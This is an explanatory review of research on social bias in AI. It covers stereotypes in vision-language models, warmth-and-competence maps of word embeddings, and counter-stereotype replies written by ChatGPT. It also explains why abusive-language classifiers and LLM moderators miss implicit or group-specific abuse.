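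Their figures also show that a model can look fair on either-or questions by ignoring the picture. When they swapped the order of the two jobs, one LLaVA model's accuracy changed by 96 percentage points, so it was choosing almost entirely by position. Changing the person's gender altered its probabilities by less than 2 points on average. This weakness in the test may partly explain why the more capable models seemed more biased, and it is another reason for caution about the null result on crime in PAIRS.

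Researchers working on remedies still cite the study by Howard and colleagues, for example in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026), but the commercial models in these tests are now more than two years old.

### Warmth and competence

Besides using image tests to reveal stereotypes in a model's output, the NRC researchers have looked for stereotypes in what people write, using a theory from social psychology called the Stereotype Content Model. In this theory, people judge a group mainly by whether its members mean well (warmth) and whether they can act on their intentions (competence). Many stereotypes are therefore favorable on one trait and unfavorable on the other. Americans often see older people as warm but not competent, which leads to pity, and rich people as competent but cold, which leads to envy.

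Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, turned the theory into a calculation on word embeddings. They started with seed words that psychologists had already classified, such as "friendly" and "sincere" for warmth and "cold" and "dishonest" for its opposite. Averaging the embeddings of each set gives the two axes:

warmth axis = average of warm words − average of cold words

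competence axis = average of competent words − average of incompetent words

The next step reduces each word's embedding from hundreds of numbers to two. It finds the a and b for which a × (warmth axis) + b × (competence axis) comes closest to the embedding. These are the word's coordinates on the map, and their signs put it in one of four quadrants, such as warm and incompetent.

Fraser and colleagues placed each group on the map by averaging the embeddings of words stereotypically associated with it, after removing outliers. The words came from StereoSet, a collection made for testing language models, in which American crowd workers wrote a stereotypical and an "anti-stereotypical" word for each group. The researchers did not use the embedding of the group's name, which could have brought in the embeddings' own bias about the group.

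The researchers checked the method in two ways. On 3,159 words from a published list that already labelled them for warmth or competence, the best embeddings gave the right sign about 85 per cent of the time. The lowest scores were 73 per cent for warmth and, with a different set of embeddings, 73 per cent for competence, so the choice of embeddings matters. The test was fairly easy, because other researchers had generated the list automatically from the seed words.

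The second check compared the map with psychological surveys. Of 24 groups, 67 per cent landed in the quadrant that the surveys predicted. Random placement would get about a quarter right, and putting every group in the cold and competent quadrant would get nearly half right, because the surveys put eleven of the groups there. One of the misses was "Arab", which came out as competent where the surveys predict the opposite. This is probably because crowd workers wrote words like "dangerous" and "violent", which suggest an ability to act. The competence axis apparently reflected power as well as skill.

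The matched images in PAIRS can show that a person's appearance changed a model's answer, but the scenes are few and artificial, and they test only stereotypes that the researchers thought of. The word map describes beliefs that people put into words, including some that nobody planned to test. But StereoSet's workers were told to produce stereotypes, so their words show stereotypes they know but may not believe. The publicly available part of the data also leaves out several groups that are often stereotyped, including Indigenous people and people with disabilities.

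The group next studied text that people had written unprompted. *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2022) extended the method to whole sentences by putting the seed words into templates such as "These people are always friendly". The method could then account for negation, which a list of separate words cannot. On Twitter data, it showed that people associate "old people" and "senior citizens" with different stereotypes, although the two labels cover much the same group.

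Other researchers have questioned how much two dimensions can capture. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), in *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, describe a later psychological model that adds a third dimension, whether the group shares one's beliefs. Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, calls the 2021 study's approach more nuanced than most, but objects that the theory leaves out power, meaning who decides which kinds of warmth and competence count, and for whom.

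### Answering a stereotype

The 2021 study also covered useful ways to reply to a stereotype. The opposite word is often a poor choice. StereoSet's workers, for example, countered the stereotype of the caring mother with "hateful" and that of the old grandfather with "young". For mixed stereotypes, Fraser and colleagues proposed keeping a group's most positive word on one dimension and replacing its most negative word on the other with an antonym. A grandfather who is "kind but feeble" becomes "kind and strong", and an entrepreneur who is "inventive but ruthless" becomes "inventive and compassionate".

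They proposed this as an idea to test later, and warned against creating new categories that people are expected to fit. Devinney's criticism shows how easily that can happen. The study suggests saying that women can be "nurturing and strong", but strength is already part of a stereotype of Black women, so a reply that counters a stereotype about one group can repeat a stereotype about another.

The group's later studies used language models to write the replies. In the first, *What Makes a Good Counter-Stereotype?* (2023), four women judged ChatGPT's replies to 18 stereotypes. They preferred replies that denounced the stereotype, warned of its consequences or showed empathy. Four raters are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a larger study reached a different result.

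In *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes* (2024), Nejadgholi, Fraser and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ten negative stereotypes about men and ten about women, using eleven strategies. They removed replies that missed the point and dropped one strategy that ChatGPT rarely managed, which left 185 replies. Seventy-five people in the United States judged these, with about twelve people rating each reply. The strategies that did best were giving facts that contradict the stereotype and stating that anyone can have the trait, while humour did worst. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023), an independent study that used replies written by people, also found that stating that anyone can have the trait was the most convincing strategy.

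On average, 36 per cent of raters considered a reply potentially offensive. They were asked whether anyone could feel offended, which makes a yes more likely, but the result still suggests that a platform could not safely post such replies automatically. Contradicting facts also worked better for stereotypes about women than for those about men. One reply defended men by claiming that they were more likely than women to give to charity and volunteer, which replaces one comparison between the sexes with another.

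These ratings measured only what people expected to work. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two highest-rated strategies changed readers' own bias. They randomly assigned 1,247 people in the United States to four groups, and each group read ten short social-media-style exchanges. One group saw only neutral topics. For the other three, five of the exchanges contained a stereotype about women, followed by a neutral reply, contradicting facts or a statement that anyone can have the trait, depending on the group.

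Participants then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, women's names share a key with family words and men's names share one with career words. Someone who associates women with family will be slower in another round, where the pairings are reversed. The score is the difference in average time divided by the spread of the times, so a delay of 100 milliseconds with a spread of 200 gives 0.5.

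The four groups' average scores did not differ significantly. Participants still rated both kinds of reply at about 64 out of 100 for effectiveness, and these ratings were unrelated to their own test scores. People over 35 showed less bias after reading contradicting facts than after reading about neutral topics (p = 0.01). Younger people, especially women, showed the opposite pattern. The study reports the difference for younger women as significant at p = 0.09, but that is above the usual 0.05 threshold even before correcting for the number of subgroups. The age pattern is worth testing again but is too uncertain to guide a platform's policy.

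Five replies is also very little exposure, as Kiritchenko and colleagues point out. And the test measured associations with family and careers, while some of the replies were about driving or emotional stability, so a reply could change someone's mind about women drivers without affecting the score.

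## Why abusive language classifiers fail: new data and explanations

Researchers usually test a classifier on text from the same collection they trained it on, so it can do well in their tests but badly on a platform. The NRC group trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another, then developed ways to find out what the classifiers had learned.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a classifier on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested it on tweets. It detected 94 per cent of the tweets labelled abusive, but only 62 per cent of the hateful ones, 35 per cent of the racist ones and 26 per cent of the sexist ones.

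The researchers also ran a program that groups texts into topics by their vocabulary. It showed that 54 per cent of the Wikipedia comments were about running the site, such as edits and copyright. When the researchers removed all of these, the classifier did as well as before on Wikipedia comments and slightly better on tweets overall, though a little worse on racist ones. Tripling a balanced training sample from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference on average. The range of topics mattered more than the amount of text, and a developer can check the topics before paying anyone to label the comments.

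The COVID-19 pandemic produced a new kind of abuse. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) tested classifiers trained on pre-pandemic text on two collections of tweets containing anti-Asian abuse. They read the abusive tweets and counted the abuse as explicit if they judged that someone who knew nothing about COVID-19 would recognise it. In one collection 85 per cent of the abuse was explicit, compared with only 8 per cent in a sample from the other. In a typical tweet from that sample, the user insisted on the name "wuhanvirus" without using a rude word.

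They measured performance by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen abusive text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.74 on the mostly explicit collection and 0.64 on the mostly implicit one. Another, trained on general tweets, scored 0.73 and 0.69.

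Classifiers could learn to detect implicit abuse, since one trained on part of the mostly implicit collection scored 0.94 on the rest. The general classifiers had difficulty with unfamiliar vocabulary as well as implicit abuse, since a classifier trained on just 2,319 pandemic tweets, with mostly explicit abuse, scored 0.86 on the mostly implicit collection. The two collections also had different labelling rules, which may account for part of the gap.

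### Concept activation vectors

To see whether a classifier connects a particular idea with abuse, Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted a method from image recognition. Its inventors had used it to ask, for example, whether a classifier associates stripes with zebras. The NRC version works like this:

1. Choose 100 texts that express the concept, such as explicit anti-Asian abuse.
2. Pick five of them at random and average the embeddings that the classifier computes for them. The result is a concept activation vector, a direction in the space of embeddings.
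3. Take 2,000 random tweets, move the embedding of each one slightly in that direction, and see whether the abuse score rises.
4. Repeat this with 1,000 different random selections of five texts and average the results.

If r₁ to r₅ are the embeddings of the five texts, r(x) is the embedding of a random tweet x, and h turns an embedding into an abuse score, the calculation is

v = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) ÷ 5

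S(x) = [h(r(x) + εv) − h(r(x))] ÷ ε, as ε shrinks towards zero

concept score = number of tweets with S(x) above zero ÷ number of tweets

The Wikipedia classifier scored 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse, which means that, on average, the small move raised the abuse score of 1,920 of the 2,000 tweets. For implicit abuse from the mostly implicit collection, it scored 0.00, the same as for a "concept" made of random tweets. The classifier trained on pandemic tweets with mostly implicit abuse scored 0.90 for the explicit abuse and 0.87 for the implicit abuse.

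These scores match the AUC results, and a developer can compute them from 100 hand-picked examples of each concept and 2,000 unlabelled tweets, without labelling a large test set. But the scores depend on which examples the developer picks. When the researchers took their implicit examples from the other collection, the Wikipedia classifier scored 0.32. This was not significantly different from the score for random tweets, but it was well above 0.00.

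The researchers then used the method to choose new training examples. To calculate a new tweet's "degree of explicitness", they average its embedding with those of two explicitly abusive tweets and calculate the concept score again. The score stays near 1 if the new tweet is also explicit, but falls if it is implicit, because its embedding pulls the average in another direction. A low score doesn't prove that a tweet is abusive, so people still have to label it.

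They added the lowest-scoring tweets from a pool of 16,000 labelled pandemic tweets to the Wikipedia training data. Adding 3,000 tweets raised AUC on the mostly implicit collection from 0.64 to 0.81 without reducing performance on Wikipedia comments. The usual approach, adding the texts about which the classifier is least confident, reached only 0.69 with 4,000 tweets, probably because a classifier can be confident and wrong about abuse it has never learned to recognise. Adding the whole pool gave 0.72.

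The real advantage is probably somewhat smaller than the reported one. The researchers chose the best number of tweets for each method using the same test results they report, and with 5,000 added tweets the two methods performed about equally well.

### Which words decide the verdict

Concept scores describe a classifier's general behaviour. A moderator or an angry user is more likely to ask why it flagged one particular post. Explanation tools usually answer by giving each word an importance score, but "important" can mean two things. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, separated them:

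necessity of a word = share of rewordings that replace the word in which the verdict changes

sufficiency of a word = share of rewordings that keep the word but replace others in which the verdict stays the same

A good hate speech classifier should flag the sentence "I hate women". The word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, because most sentences that mention women are harmless. If a classifier still flags the sentence after "I hate" is replaced with something innocent, it is reacting to the mere mention of women.

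The method needs believable rewordings. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and a classifier may behave oddly on those for reasons unrelated to the deleted words. Balkır and colleagues instead used a language model that fills gaps with phrases of one to seven word pieces, and they trained it further only on text that people had labelled harmless. A model trained on all kinds of text might fill the gap beside "women" with an insult. The classifier would then correctly flag the new sentence, but the method would wrongly attribute the flag to the word "women". The replacements were varied, as in "I hate surprises", but not always fluent.

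They took their test sentences from HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English texts that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. Many come from templates filled in with the name of one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Some of the texts are hateful, some are harmless or friendly mentions of a group, and some attack a person or a thing, such as cauliflower, rather than a protected group.

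Balkır and colleagues trained two classifiers on each of three collections, one with labels for hate and one with broader labels for abuse. They calculated scores for "women" and "Muslims" in explicitly hateful sentences, then checked whether these scores predicted the classifiers' mistakes on other sentences. In the hate classifier trained on the 2018 tweet collection by Antigoni Founta and colleagues, the sufficiency score was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". That classifier wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless mentions of women and 78 per cent of harmless mentions of Muslims.

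Low necessity scores predicted a different mistake, flagging attacks on objects. The classifier trained on the same tweets with abuse labels had the lowest necessity scores of the six, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and it flagged 37 per cent of these attacks. The classifier with the highest necessity scores flagged none.

The researchers compared their scores with those from SHAP and LIME, two standard tools that give each word a single importance score. The table shows the average scores for the word "Muslims" in hateful sentences and each classifier's false positive rate on harmless mentions of Muslims.

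| Training data and labels | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.78 |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.78 |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.22 |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.82 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.96 |

The abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson tweets had almost the same SHAP score, although one wrongly flagged more than three times as many harmless mentions as the other. Their sufficiency scores were clearly different. Balkır and colleagues also criticise LIME for a score near zero on the Davidson hate classifier, which flagged 78 per cent of harmless mentions. LIME's averages rise with the false positive rates here, but they are all tiny and vary so much between sentences that one classifier's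 score is of very little use on its own. For "women", the averages don't follow the false positive rates at all closely.

This is good evidence that a single importance score can hide a serious bias. But it covers only two of HateCheck's seven groups, and every sentence is short, in English and built from a template. In the sentiment tests, small changes to the wording of templates altered some results. The method is also slow because it needs about 100 rewordings for each word, so it suits an audit better than explaining every decision on a large platform.

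Classifiers can also give too much weight to words for negative emotions, such as disgust and anger, as they do to identity terms. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships Learned by Abusive Language Classifiers*. These words are common in both abusive posts and people's accounts of discrimination. A classifier that treats such a word as enough to make any text abusive has learned what the researchers call a false global sufficiency, and it can penalise people for describing how others have treated them. The researchers tested three public classifiers on 140 HateCheck sentences that call a group something like "disgusting" and 140 that tell people to stop saying so. Their measure is 1 minus the average accuracy over all possible thresholds for flagging a text, so a classifier that can't tell the two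 kinds of sentence apart scores 0.5. TweetEval, which was trained on tweets, scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.40 and 0.41.

Concept activation vectors also showed, without labelled test sentences, that TweetEval was the worst of the three. Describing a protected group with negative emotion words raised TweetEval's abuse score at least three times as strongly as it raised the other two classifiers' scores. The researchers warn against treating such figures as absolute, because they built the vectors slightly differently from those in the 2022 study, and even random tweets now received average concept scores of 0.5 to 0.7 instead of zero.

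### Hostility to the poor

No explanation method can make up for a type of abuse that is missing from the training data. The philosopher Adela Cortina coined the word aporophobia for rejection of and contempt for poor people. In *Aporophobia*, Kiritchenko, Curto and colleagues (2023) searched nine widely used English collections of toxic text for it. Most contained only a few dozen texts that mentioned poor people. The exception was a collection of about two million comments from news sites, with 19,140 such mentions. But when the researchers reread 300 of its comments about the poor that no annotator had marked as toxic, they judged 54 to be aporophobic. Three public classifiers caught between 0 and 7 per cent of these 54.

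The annotators had been asked about general incivility, while the researchers were looking for contempt towards one group, so they disagreed partly because their definitions differed. Even so, a classifier trained on the annotators' labels learns to treat such comments as acceptable.

Two years later the group published its own collection, DRAX, with researchers at the United Nations University and the University of Ottawa. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,816 English tweets from North America, Europe, Africa, South Asia, Oceania and other or unidentified places. The researchers collected tweets with neutral terms such as "low-income", because searching for insults would have found mostly explicit abuse. They then sorted a sample of 600,000 into topics, as in the 2020 Wikipedia study, and drew tweets from the 15 most relevant ones.

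Of the tweets, 520 express the writer's own hostility, 723 report or criticise the hostility of others, and 573 do neither. The second group can help teach a classifier to distinguish expressing a prejudice from criticising it. The best classifier in the study still mistook criticism for prejudice in a tweet pointing out that people wrongly assume the homeless are drug addicts.

That classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, reached an F1-score of 0.64. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were correctly flagged with the share of relevant texts that were found, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o, given nine examples in its instructions, reached 0.63. These results are modest, but two people working independently gave the same label to only 71 per cent of the tweets before they discussed their differences. Curto and colleagues think such a classifier may already be good enough to follow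 large shifts in public attitudes, which is much easier than judging individual posts.

### Language models as moderators

Many researchers and platforms now ask a general language model whether a text is hateful instead of training a classifier. On HateCheck, these models are far better than the classifiers of 2022. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026. Each model's accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, was at least 95 per cent.

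The models' error rates differed by group. Wang and Song used 421 templates that were identical for all seven groups except for the identity term. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash, and the other two models showed little or no clear difference. The models' stated reasons also varied by group. Hy4 Preview classified a sentence about not being able to stand "women like you" as a personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

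A definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly narrow either gap. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and with that definition Hy4 Preview missed more of the hateful sentences about them. A platform that writes its policy into the instructions may weaken protection for any group the policy leaves out.

Over-flagging of identity terms had mostly disappeared. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless texts about Black people, but 8 of the 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves. HateCheck includes such texts for only some groups. Like the 2023 classifiers, another model often flagged texts that quoted hate speech in order to object to it.

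Dedicated detectors haven't improved as much. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested several on texts written by language models, and all but one had trouble with texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

Language models can also pass on errors when they label training data. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied TikTok comments about immigration. For classifiers trained on a language model's labels, comments about border control were four to five times as common among the false positives as in the whole test set. For a classifier trained on human labels, they were 2.4 times as common. The test set had only about eleven such comments, so a larger test is needed to confirm the difference.

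Most HateCheck sentences are blunt, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a classifier can detect implicit abuse. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,745 hateful posts as reasonable-sounding arguments. These typically combine a widely shared value, such as safety, with a claim about a group, and leave the reader to conclude that the group should be removed. GPT-5 mini detected 92 per cent of the original posts, 70 per cent of the rewritten ones and 50 per cent of a third version that hid the hostility further. The detection rate fell from 83 to 36 and then 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from 71 to 17 and then less than 1 per cent for a small version of Llama Guard.

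Some of the decline on the most veiled posts reflects ambiguity, since human reviewers found a hostile position in only 64 per cent of a sample of them. But reviewers found one in 85 per cent of the simpler rewritten posts, and most of the systems missed far more of these than ambiguity would explain. Su and colleagues did not test harmless posts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. Their results show how much implicit abuse these systems miss, but not whether a stricter system would also remove ordinary political argument.

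The models seem to struggle most with working out what a post implies. When Su and colleagues added the unstated premise, for instance that the group harms the community, one small model's detection rate on the most veiled posts rose from 23 to 92 per cent. The rate rose partly because the premise states the hostility outright, and a moderator would have to supply that premise without knowing in advance that the post was hostile. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) explores a related approach, in which a language model writes background on a post to help a classifier judge it. This might have helped with the pandemic tweets, which were abusive only to readers who knew what "wuhanvirus" was meant to suggest.
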